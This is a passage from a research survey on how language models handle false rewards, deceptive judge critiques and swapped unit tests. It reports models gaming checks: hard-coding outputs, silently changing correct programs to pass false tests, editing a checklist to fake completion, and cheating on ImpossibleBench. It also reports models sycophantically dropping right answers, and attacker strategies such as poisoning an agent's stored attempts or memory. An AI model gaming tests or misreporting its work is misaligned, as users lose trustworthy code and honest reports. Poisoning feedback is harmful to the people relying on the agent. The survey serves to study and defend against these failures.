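(The last row comes from the paper's appendix, where some of the other figures differ slightly. Reuse of the best attempt in last place is 14.9% there.)

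Flipping rewards shifted the model's behavior in the expected direction, but only slightly. Marking the worst attempt as the best raised its reuse from 2.5% to 3.0%, and marking the best as the worst cut its reuse from 3.0% to 1.6%. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt, with its reward unchanged, had a much larger effect, raising its reuse to 13.2%.

The model also hardly responded to being told that everything had failed. With true rewards, 30.5% of its new programs repeated one of the ten stored attempts. When every reward was zero, about 27% did, and with an instruction to try a different direction, about 30% did. Without any stored attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of programs matched one of the ten by coincidence.

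Replay counts only near-exact copies, so Kwon and colleagues also measured how much more likely an attempt became when it was in the prompt. Without rewards, showing the worst attempt raised its average log-probability per token by 0.416. With a true reward the increase was 0.360, and with a false one it was 0.474. Kwon and colleagues emphasise that adding a reward changed the increase by at most 0.058, about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt without rewards. But an attacker replaces a true reward with a false one, which changes the increase by 0.114, or 27% of that effect.

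On MBPP, the average score was about 0.25 when the attempts in the prompt were intact programs. Unexpectedly, it stayed there when the researchers shuffled the programs' lines or inserted a random token that stopped them from running. It fell to 0.12 when the attempts were for a different problem. The researchers conclude that the model draws on the surface form of relevant attempts, much as earlier work found that demonstrations can help even with random labels.

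### Why the results differ

The kind of task may explain part of the conflict. In a coding problem, the model can read an old program and partly judge for itself whether it works, so a score adds little. It can't judge for itself what a bank calls a certain request or which words a hidden abstract contains. In the simplest case, a bandit task, the model chooses between buttons that differ only in their rewards. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports that a simple reward-learning rule approximates language models' choices in such tasks well. If this explanation is right, false scores are most dangerous when the model can't check them independently, such as when it ranks unfamiliar suppliers by customer ratings. No study has yet varied this factor by itself.

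Studies on both sides of the dispute used ScienceWorld, however, so the task can't be the whole explanation. Song and colleagues showed the model the reward after each action, such as 66 points for focusing on the right substance. Kwon and colleagues showed it a total for each attempt. A total doesn't show which action earned the points, so it is harder to use, and a false total may be easier to ignore.

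Filtering explains the largest gains on the classification tasks but not the whole disagreement. With all the answers in the prompt, true verdicts still beat inverted ones by at least 13 points. Filtering also helped on the coding tasks, where the model did better with the highest-scoring stored attempts in its prompt than with the lowest-scoring ones. The score can therefore greatly affect the system's performance even if the model ignores the number in its prompt.

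The format of the reward probably also matters. The classification tests used words. In ScienceWorld, flipped and true numerical rewards produced indistinguishable results, but when Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with four grades from "failure" to "success", flipped rewards did worse than true ones. This fits the earlier finding that verbal critiques work better than numerical ones. A developer who switches from numbers to words to help a model learn may also make it easier to steer with false feedback.

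Telling the model how to use rewards seems to matter less than asking it to write a short thought before answering. The ScienceWorld prompt told the model to imitate high-return behaviour and avoid repeating low-return behaviour, but numerical rewards still made little difference. On the coding problems, with true rewards, asking for a written thought raised reuse of the best attempt from 3.0% to 5.7% and cut reuse of the worst from 2.5% to 1.3%. A model that reasons about its rewards may also be easier to mislead with false ones, but the researchers did not test written reasoning with flipped rewards.

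The evidence on model size is mixed. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a ten-button bandit whose history repeated one action many times. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, whatever its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the action with the highest reward so far. Such a model should be easier to mislead with one inflated reward, since it tends to settle early on whichever action looks best. Kaneko and Baldwin also found that scores correlated more strongly with changes in probability in larger models (0.65 to 0.74 in Llama 3 70B, 0.52 to 0.61 in the 8B version).

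In the experiment with 360 pairs, every model from Qwen-3-4B to GPT-5-mini had between zero and two reward-sensitive problems out of 30 on each benchmark. The stronger models gained more from seeing old attempts but did not become visibly more sensitive to the scores. On the classification tasks, Qwen2.5 models improved steadily with size. The smallest reached 36% on Banking77, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, reached 79%. The program had already removed the wrong answers in those runs, so the results show that larger models imitate good examples better, but not how they treat a false verdict.

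### Where an attacker has more leverage

If position and selection affect a model more than scores do, an attacker who chooses which attempts a system stores, or their order, may have more influence than one who only edits scores. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved an attacker. The replay results also limit it, because the large effects occurred only for the best attempt. Putting the worst attempt last raised its reuse only to 3.2%, and adding five extra copies raised it to 3.5%.

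An attacker therefore can't count on a model copying an obviously broken program just because it comes last. A program that passes every test but contains a security flaw would work better. Its high score would be real, so the attacker would only need to place it last or store it several times. Someone who just wants the system to fail could fill the memory with attempts at other problems, which halved the score on MBPP when the researchers tried it.

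Evidence from agents with long-term memory supports the same conclusion. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too, including its mistakes. One of their agents writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. Its accuracy was 16.9% with a fixed memory of 100 correct examples. Storing every new attempt lowered this to 13.0%, while storing only attempts that matched the known answer raised it to 38.9%. When a language model decided what to store, accuracy was 31.4%.

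In a system like that, the verdict determines what enters the memory, so a false verdict can do harm even if the agent never reads it. Suppose a program stores only answers marked correct, and the model is right 17% of the time, as Llama was at first on Banking77. Out of 1,000 answers, 170 are right and 830 are wrong. If an attacker inverts a random 10% of the verdicts, the program stores 153 right answers and 83 wrong ones, so 35% of the stored answers are wrong. Once the model is right 66% of the time, the same attack makes only about 5% of newly stored answers wrong, so the attack does the most damage early on. Monea and colleagues tested 10% inversion only in the version that kept both right and wrong answers, where this amplification doesn't occur.

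Editing scores is a weak attack when the scores only appear as numbers beside the attempts, but it could be a strong one when software uses them to filter, sort or retrieve attempts. A developer can tell which case applies by checking where the program reads the scores.

### Larger models and other kinds of memory

Kwon and colleagues state several limits to their results. They tested no models above 100 billion parameters. They tried memories that store summaries instead of raw attempts in only a few side experiments, and they leave open whether their findings about rewards apply to such memories. They did not test models trained specifically to learn from rewards. This is a serious limit because false rewards do mislead the small transformer trained for that purpose. The researchers used only standard prompts and did not explore cases where the reward strongly contradicts what the model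 already prefers.

No direct reply to Song and colleagues' paper seems to have appeared between October and early December 2026, nor has a test of flipped rewards on a larger model. They did test Llama 4 Maverick, which has well over 100 billion parameters, but only with unaltered rewards. It improved on mathematics and creative writing.

The closest evidence on larger models concerns the stored attempts themselves. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team that fooled judges with empty answers) altered the memories of agents built on 13 models. Performance fell sharply when they emptied the stored attempts or replaced them with irrelevant ones, and the pattern held for Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also conclude that agents use the order of steps within an attempt, whereas shuffling the steps had made no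 difference to Qwen-3.5-9B. This may be because their agents had to adapt successful attempts at similar tasks, while Qwen-3.5-9B read attempts at the same task it was solving and may only have needed to recognise a useful action.

Damaging the summaries in these memories hardly affected the agents. Even when summaries were the only memory, agents did better with them than without them, but randomly altering their key parts made little difference. An agent that ignores a garbled lesson may well still follow one that is coherent but wrong. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a faulty rule guides an agent's next attempts and the agent derives new rules from those attempts, so the error returns even when the agent no longer uses the original rule directly.

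Neither study tested lessons that an attacker had written to be convincing, or lessons that a model had drawn from false scores. False scores could do more harm in a memory of lessons than beside raw attempts, because the model that writes the lessons may take the scores as true and turn them into written advice, which models seem to follow more readily than numbers.

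## False critiques from a deceptive judge

General language models often make little use of scores, but they respond to written criticism, and a dishonest judge can make its criticism sound well founded. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, measured how often such criticism makes a model abandon a correct answer. These critiques only argue that the answer is wrong, without the commands found in text that attackers plant in ranked documents.

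In the paper's illustration, a model correctly gives the chemical symbol for gold as Au. The judge remarks that people often confuse it with Ag and suggests reconsidering. The model then changes its answer to Ag, the symbol for silver.

### Intent and knowledge

Ming and colleagues classify judges by their intent and what they know. A constructive judge tries to help. A hypercritical judge calls every answer wrong. A malicious judge objects only to right answers, so it has to know which ones are right.

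A judge with no knowledge sends a stock complaint that gives no reasons. A judge with only its own knowledge is a language model without web access, which writes a critique of the specific answer and can make up support for it. The team tried this judge in two styles. The "strategic" style cites invented studies and statistics in a scholarly tone, while the "persuasive" style tries to create doubt in ordinary conversation. A judge with web access quotes real pages.

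The answering models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, both since superseded. The latter is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. In most tests, the same model both answered and judged. The researchers told the answering model to assess the feedback critically and to change its answer only when warranted. All their results come from tests with this warning, so they don't show how much it helped.

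### One round of criticism

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, stock complaints alone cut accuracy from 96.5% to 76.0% for GPT-4o and from about 98% to 93% for o4-mini. The table gives accuracy after one critique from a malicious judge that relies on its own knowledge. The last column gives the share of right answers that the model gave up under the more harmful critique style.

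| Questions | Model | No critique | Strategic critique | Persuasive critique | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | GPT-4o | 96.5% | 52.6% | 61.6% | 45% |
| | o4-mini | 97.6% | 94.6% | 90.5% | 7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-4o | 44.1% | 18.4% | 17.7% | 60% |
| | o4-mini | 68.7% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 21% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | GPT-4o | 34.4% | 22.0% | 18.8% | 45% |
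| | o4-mini | 20.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 39% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | GPT-4o | 87.1% | 31.8% | 40.4% | 63% |
| | o4-mini | 91.3% | 84.6% | 71.7% | 21% |

On ARC-Challenge, critiques that cited invented studies harmed GPT-4o far more than complaints without evidence did. They harmed o4-mini no more than those complaints did, and the conversational style misled o4-mini more on all four datasets.

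The drop in accuracy understates the damage on hard questions. On SimpleQA, o4-mini lost only 8 points, but that was 39% of its correct answers. But some correct answers to multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses, and a model has little basis for defending a guess. If GPT-4o answered each GPQA question either correctly from knowledge or by picking one of the four options at random, its score of 44.1% would mean that about 42% of its correct answers were guesses. The same calculation gives 15% for o4-mini. Guessing could therefore explain a good part of the losses on GPQA, but almost none of those on ARC-Challenge.

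A stronger judge can do more harm. Under a malicious judge, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 57.2% on ARC-Challenge and from 34.8% to 18.8% on WinoGrande when GPT-4.1 wrote the strategic critiques instead of Qwen itself. Changing the judge made hardly any difference with persuasive critiques, so GPT-4.1 seems to be better mainly at inventing evidence.

Since each model usually faced its own critiques, o4-mini might have looked steady only because its false critiques were unconvincing. A later experiment makes that unlikely. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers and tested them on one another. Which model was challenged explained 77% of the variation in how often answers flipped, while which model wrote the argument explained 12%. The steadiest models also wrote the most effective wrong arguments. GPT-5.1, for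 example, was among the hardest to flip and wrote almost a quarter of the arguments that worked on the most models.

### Web evidence that is partly true

Judges with web access needed a separate benchmark, because a search won't find credible evidence against a settled fact such as the capital of France. Ming and colleagues took questions from existing datasets and had an agent based on GPT-4.1 search the web for evidence supporting an answer other than the official one. The agent repeated the search three times, and the team kept a question only if the agent found plausible evidence every time. The resulting benchmark, WAFER-QA, has 708 questions that stand alone and 574 that come with a passage containing the answer.

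Most models lost over half their accuracy after a single critique of this kind, though o4-mini lost less. This is the paper's most alarming result and the hardest to interpret, because the filter selects questions whose official answer is open to challenge. It kept about 10% of the questions from one source dataset and 26% from another. The team also left out subjects such as abstract algebra, where most questions have only one defensible answer.

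One question asks which product can be made with petroleum as a raw material. The official answer is plastic soda bottles, and the alternative is aluminium cans. The judge cites a refinery in Washington State that turns crude oil into calcined coke, which aluminium smelters around the world use. This is true, and it is a reasonable objection to the question. A model that switches to aluminium cans has therefore chosen the worse answer without accepting a false claim.

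The results were similar when the question came with a passage that settled the answer, which suggests that ambiguity is not the whole explanation. The models were also poor at expressing doubt. In another test on the stand-alone questions, the researchers told the models that they could give several answers if necessary. The models did so, or noted the ambiguity, in only 14% to 27% of cases with a hypercritical judge and 8% to 15% with a malicious one. In the petroleum case, the ideal response would keep the plastic bottles and concede the point about smelting.

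### Judges without an answer key

An attacker often doesn't know which answers are right. A hypercritical judge doesn't need to know, because it attacks right and wrong answers alike. With strategic critiques, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge to 54.6%. It appears less harmful on the harder questions in GPQA, where GPT-4o scored 33.9% under a strategic hypercritical judge and 18.4% under a malicious one. But the score under the hypercritical judge is higher partly because the model changes some wrong answers to right ones when the judge attacks them.

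These recoveries are weak evidence that the criticism helped. GPT-4o recovered 31% to 37% of its wrong answers on GPQA, depending on the type of critique. A model that picked one of the three remaining options at random would recover 33%. WinoGrande questions have only two options, so a model that switched whenever it was criticized would recover every wrong answer. GPT-4o recovered 66% to 78% of them. On SimpleQA, which has no answer options, it recovered only 4% to 15%.

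Over four rounds with a hypercritical judge, the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B alternately fell and rose. One of their most common sequences was right, wrong, right, wrong, right, as would be expected if a model hesitated between two options and switched each time the judge rejected its current choice. A developer who checked accuracy only after an even number of rounds could miss much of this instability. The most common sequences for the reasoning model o4-mini did not alternate in this way.

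An attacker who wants a particular answer doesn't need to know the right answer. Someone who wants an agent to recommend a certain supplier can argue for that supplier. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that four other models had all chosen the same wrong answer. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers. In 84% of those cases they switched to the answer attributed to the other models, which shows that this kind of pressure can steer a model toward a chosen answer as well as make it fail.

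### Reasoning models under repeated challenge

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested whether newer reasoning models hold their ground. They gave nine models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model was right, they challenged it eight times in random order, with messages such as "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to expertise or a suggested wrong answer. Their main score was

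$$\sum_i s_i\,\gamma^i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer in round $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. They set $\gamma$ below ½, so an early failure costs more than all the later ones put together.

Eight of the nine models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the best initial accuracy (94.9%) but gave up a right answer at least once on 347 of 664 questions (52%). It usually returned to the right answer later. DeepSeek-R1 gave up a right answer at least once on 40% of questions, and GPT-5.1 on 33 of 578 (6%). Reasoning evidently helps most models, but it does not guarantee that they will keep a right answer.

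Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model, while the appeal to expertise was the least effective overall. Expertise seemed more effective in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026), where four models adopted a wrong answer 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an expert, compared with 12.5% when it attributed it to a majority. The results probably differ because the expert in that paper named an answer, whereas the expert in the eight-round test only said that the model was wrong. The two experiments also tested different models.

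Li and colleagues then tried a defence that had worked on older models, which writes the model's confidence in each answer into the conversation. Average accuracy on GPT-5.1 was 98.5% without the defence, 98.3% to 98.4% with it, and 98.9% with random confidence values. These differences are tiny, and GPT-5.1 was already so steady that no defence could have helped much. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' confidence, which clustered around 93% whether the answers were right or wrong and so gave little indication of which ones to defend.

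All eight challenges were one or two sentences long and gave no evidence. Detailed arguments are more dangerous. In an experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, arguments of up to ten sentences, without overt social pressure, made GPT-5.1 abandon 23% of its correct answers. The rate ranged across models from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. The team turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may overstate the danger to a model that uses it.

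Telling the models that they had written the argument in an earlier session raised the flip rate for all seven, by 7 points on average and by 19 for the smallest Qwen model. This matters for agents with memory, because their stored lessons are presented as their own earlier conclusions.

In the most recent test, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5. They ran each conversation with and without a line of pushback so that they could subtract the changes a model makes anyway. On moral questions, a confident contrary opinion moved GPT-5-mini's verdicts by 38 points, while a mild expression of doubt moved them by only 5. Haiku 4.5 moved more under mild doubt (22 points) than under a contrary opinion (13 points). Across ten of the models, susceptibility to contrary opinions was almost unrelated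 to susceptibility to plain doubt. Opus 5 hardly moved under either kind of pushback.

On arithmetic problems, the same pushback had opposite effects on two Anthropic models. Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and a contrary opinion reversed its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer would count Sonnet's corrections as failures. None of these three later studies tested a reasoning model with its reasoning turned on against detailed invented evidence, so o4-mini's losses remain the best guide to that case.

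### Sycophancy as an explanation

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false, would explain why a complaint without reasons has any effect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a 2026 audit of a sycophancy benchmark, cites a 2023 experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped an average of 46% of answers across ten models. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, a 2026 study of reasoning models, provides more direct evidence. When the stronger models failed under repeated pushback, they most often reasoned correctly to the right option and then gave a wrong final answer.

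Other results fit sycophancy less well. Hussain and Nielbo found that the 23 models were less likely to follow other models that claimed to be certain, and slightly more likely to follow them when they gave a one-line reason. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) showed four models a note supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion. All four corrected themselves less often, on average, when the note was presented as the user's opinion. Sycophancy alone would have the opposite effect. Models seem to weigh arguments to some extent, so false arguments can mislead them.

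*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three small open models were already sycophantic before preference training, such as RLHF and DPO. Sycophancy is usually attributed to this training because people often prefer agreeable responses. The study compared versions of each model that its developers had released from each stage of training. On all three benchmarks, the models had at least 92% as much sycophancy before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

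The benchmark closest to a false critique measures how often a model drops a right answer after a rebuttal. The three models did this most often before they had any training in answering requests. One model's rate fell from 66% at that stage to 43% in its final form, another's from 59% to 46%, and the third's from 78% to 68%. This may be because a model at that stage only continues text, and in ordinary text a correction often follows an objection. Preference training can still make the problem worse in particular cases. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* describes a chemistry model that abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers when told they were wrong and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. The damage was greatest after preference training.

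### Resisting false criticism and accepting true criticism

A model that ignored all criticism would be safe from a deceptive judge, but nobody could correct it. Most work on sycophancy measures only how often a model gives up right answers. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model that got a question wrong accepts the right answer from others. They tested five prompts meant to reduce conformity, and on MMLU each one reduced how often models accepted true corrections by more than it increased how often they kept their own right answers. The strongest prompt, called Reflection, helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers but made them accept 15.3 points fewer true corrections.

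Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the feedback is false. Suppose that an attacker controls a fraction $p$ of the critiques and argues for a wrong answer whenever the model is right. The rest come from honest judges, who give the right answer whenever the model is wrong. If the model's initial accuracy is $a$, Reflection changes its final accuracy, in percentage points, by

$$7.9\,p\,a - 15.3\,(1-p)(1-a).$$

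The 23 models got about three quarters of the MMLU questions right. At that accuracy, the prompt helps only if the contamination rate is above about 39%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the threshold would be about 9%, if the same trade-off held.

Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the five prompts themselves to avoid this problem. Much like the warning in the deceptive-judge experiments, it instructs the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it can state. With this prompt, resistance rose by 4.9 points and acceptance fell by 10.7 points. A prompt can make a model more or less likely to change its answer, but it gives the model no new information about which critic is right.

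Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it resist true evidence. Ma and colleagues trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, this reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave way by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model accepted true evidence by about 50 points. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training improved both behaviors. Training for both goals together improved both in 9 of 16 model-dataset combinations. It worked least well on Qwen3-8B, which had been the steadiest model before training.

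This may be partly because the attention heads and neurons that drive a model to resist pressure overlap substantially with those that drive it to accept evidence. The test was also easier than facing a deceptive judge, because the true corrections contained evidence and the false pushback did not. A model could learn to change its answer only when given evidence, but that rule would fail against a judge who invents studies.

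Reasoning before answering helped only on some questions. Hussain and Nielbo showed the models the others' answer and asked them to reason through the question before giving their own. In subjects where one can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither significantly. On GPQA, where the models could seldom complete a correct derivation, it raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered acceptance by 10.0. This may help explain why *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, another 2026 study of conformity, found that step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce harmful changes while preserving useful ones.

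When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a full calculation that contained one error, the model defended the wrong result against expressions of doubt more firmly than when it saw only the result. It still corrected the error in 38% to 57% of its replies.

Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or a software tool to help more than the model's own reasoning, because the model would not have to complete the derivation itself. They have not tested this. The tool's output would also be feedback, so it would help only if nobody had falsified the page or test it came from.

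## Wrong test results given to coding models

A correct program will fail a test whose expected output is wrong, even though a failed test looks more objective than a critique in words. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) uses a typical feedback message, which states that the model's code is incorrect and lists the input, the program's output and the expected output. This gives a model more specific information than the numerical pass rates that Qwen-3.5-9B hardly used, because it includes an input and the exact output needed to pass the test.

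### One program and one false test

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list and specifies that it should average the two middle elements when the list has an even length. The model writes a correct program:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

The user has two tests. The expected output is 2 for [1, 2, 9] and 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. Someone then swaps the expected outputs. The model reads that its program returned 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and that the expected output was 2.

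The model could keep its program and let the test fail. It could add the line `if xs == [1, 2, 3, 4]: return 2`, which passes the test but breaks the function for that one input. It could change the last line to `return s[n // 2 - 1]`, which returns the lower of the two middle elements. This also passes the test, but it does far more damage than the special case because it gives wrong answers for every even-length list whose middle elements differ. A reviewer might well miss the error, since some programs do define the median that way. The model could also keep its program and tell the user that the test contradicts the request.

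In-context reward hacking is when a model exploits flawed feedback to get a better result, without any change to its weights. Pan, Jones and colleagues described it in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues showed models their rewards and told them to reflect before trying again. In 2% of runs, GPT-4o-mini eventually edited a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. It never did this in 10,000 separate attempts.

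The term applies only loosely to false tests. A model that adds a special case for one input is exploiting the test, but a model that changes the rule may be treating the test as correct. The finished program often doesn't show which happened.

### The COBALT experiment

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied posterior sampling, tested how models respond to false tests in *COBALT*. They took competition problems with four public tests each, plus hidden tests that the model never sees. In each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two public tests whose outputs differed, as in the median example. This gave 184 altered problems.

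The model writes a program, and the system runs it on the public tests and returns a test that the program failed. The model then revises the program, up to eight times, but can't edit the tests. The hidden tests, which are all correct, measure whether each version works.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a setting where most tests are right, but two of the four public tests for each problem are false. All the feedback on a correct program is false, because the program passes the two true tests and fails the two false ones, and the system returns only failures. This selection happens automatically, whereas a malicious judge would have to know which answers are right to attack only those.

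The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all the hidden tests, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, COBALT training | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| The same, with false tests in training | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.5 |
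| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| R1-Distill 8B, COBALT training | 40.3 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| The same, with false tests in training | 42.5 | 44.1 | 40.3 |

All six models that were not trained on false tests got worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost 18 points, although its accuracy kept rising over successive revisions when the tests were correct. GPT-5's accuracy alternately fell and rose, much as GPT-4o's did when a judge rejected every answer. GPT-5 tended to change a correct program to pass a false test, then undo the change when the next round returned a correct test.

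Chen and colleagues counted a revision as a clear case of giving way to false feedback if it newly passed the false test in the feedback and still passed all the true public tests. GPT-5 made 879 such revisions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 698. For each model, these came from about 300 attempts, or 10% of the total. GPT-5's were concentrated in 30 problems, while Claude's were spread over 57. The real rate is probably higher, because the count excludes revisions that passed a false test but failed a true one.

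### How the programs changed

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort these revisions into three main types, and its labels matched their own on 47 of 50 examples. In hard coding, the program checks for the test's input and returns the false output. One revision to a program that tests whether a number is prime added a line that returned "True" for 0. The previous version already treated 2 as not prime, which a comment in the code attributed to earlier feedback.

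In logic overfitting, the model adds a general-looking rule to fit the false test, but the program is still written to solve the original problem. The added rule is not always harmful. One false test contained an input that the problem forbids, and the rule added to handle it had no effect on permitted inputs.

Semantic drifting, where the program solves a different problem, was the most common type for most models, at 40% to 70% of cases. In one problem, a shopper can steal items only while the cashier is busy with other items. A test listed three items that take the cashier no time, so the shopper has to pay the full 111. The false expected output was 0. The model deleted the code for this case and let the shopper skip the checkout, and the new program returned 0 for every input.

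### Training on false tests

COBALT is a training method that collects trajectories of up to three programs with their feedback, cuts them into partial trajectories, and trains a model to write the next program from each one. Ordinary COBALT training made the models better programmers, but clear cases of giving way also became more common. R1-Distill 8B's count rose from 61 to 196, and Qwen3 8B's from 229 to 855. About half of the 855 were hard coding, which was rare in most other models. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of training amplifies reward hacking. The accuracy figures support this less clearly than the counts do. Over eight revisions, R1-Distill 8B lost about 5 points with or without the training, while Qwen3 8B lost 5.5 points with it and 4.0 without. A better programmer also has more opportunities to be counted, because a revision counts only if it passes all the true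 public tests.

To make the models more robust, the team reran stored programs on swapped tests and put the false results into the partial trajectories. The altered examples made up about a third of the new training set and required no new model-generated text. Training on them reduced the number of clear cases from 196 to 119 for R1-Distill 8B and from 855 to 85 for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3's accuracy now rose over the revisions, but R1-Distill's gains had disappeared by the fifth revision.

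Training on false tests made the model more robust to them, but it also made the model less likely to pass true tests. Without false tests in its training, Qwen3 8B produced a program that passed the test in the feedback 65% of the time when the test was true and 15% when it was false. Training on false tests lowered these rates to 52% and 2%. On problems that the original model could solve fairly often, the rate for true tests stayed at about 74%. The decline on true tests was therefore mainly on hard problems, where the trained model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a correct test might be wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent competition problems with correct tests, accuracy after eight revisions fell only from 38.0% to 37.4%.

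This defence needs correct answers during training, as the transformers trained on poisoned rewards did, and here the hidden tests provide them. Training and evaluation also used the same kind of random swap, so resistance to swapped outputs may not carry over to other kinds of false tests. The bandit model trained on fixed attackers, for example, did badly against adaptive ones.

### When a test is the specification

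A model that disregarded every surprising test would also program poorly, because tests often supply details that a request leaves out. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to write functions, such as one that removes duplicates from a list. One set of examples kept the values in their original order and another sorted them, and both fit the request. Qwen3.8-27B followed both sets correctly in 66% of such pairs, while the two weakest models did so in 11%. When the request stated the rule in words, Qwen3.8-27B implemented both versions every time.

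In the same study, Liang and colleagues put false expected outputs into prompts whose descriptions already determined the correct answer. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy was 94% with correct examples, 90% with none and 64% with false ones. On MBPP+, the corresponding figures were 80%, 71% and 47%. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models weakest at following tests, lost only about 10 points to false examples on each benchmark. The pattern suggests that models that learn better from true tests may also be easier to mislead with false ones, though Liang and colleagues caution that they have not shown a causal link. The models had step-by-step reasoning turned off, and usually every example in the prompt was false, so the losses may overstate the effect of a single bad test.

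The right response depends on whether the request specifies the behavior being tested. If the user asked only for "the median", a test that requires the lower middle element is useful information, and the model should follow it. If the user asked for the average of the two middle elements, the same test contradicts the request. The test may be wrong, or the request may be out of date, and only the user can say which. It is better for the model to report the conflict than to keep its program without explaining the failing test, or to silently change the program to do something the user did not ask for.

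### Do models report the conflict?

The COBALT experiment did not measure whether models reported that a test was wrong. A model that explained why the test was wrong scored the same as one that kept its program without comment.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests so that no program could pass them and still follow the specification, then counted every pass as cheating. The models could also edit the test files, though the instructions forbade it. With one expected value changed per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks drawn from real software projects but only 2.9% of competition problems. In one of the more elaborate cases, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text.

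Instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on a version of the competition problems in which two tests contradicted each other. GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when instructed to implement the specification and pass all tests, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. With the second instruction, OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

On the software projects, Zhong and colleagues also let models end the task by flagging it for a human. On the version with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on unaltered tasks fell only slightly, which suggests the models raised few false alarms. These results are the best available evidence that models will report a conflict if they have a clear way to do so, although the benchmark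 counts passes and doesn't check whether each report identified the right fault.

Newer models still have this problem. In *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of altered software tasks. When asked directly whether each task's tests contradicted its description, the same model identified 60% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unaltered tasks, by a majority of five votes. If both results cover the same altered tasks, the model cheated on at least 41% of them even though it could identify the conflict when asked.

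SpecGuard checks a task before any coding agent starts. One model translates the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. A proof checker then confirms any contradiction between the two translations. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system found 57% of the conflicts and gave no verdict on some others. It wrongly cleared 8%, compared with 40% for the direct question. The proof depends on faithful translations, and a manual check found 52 of 60 faithful. On 22 real conflicts from public software projects, the system found nine, missed one and reached no verdict on twelve.

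### Accidental and planted faults

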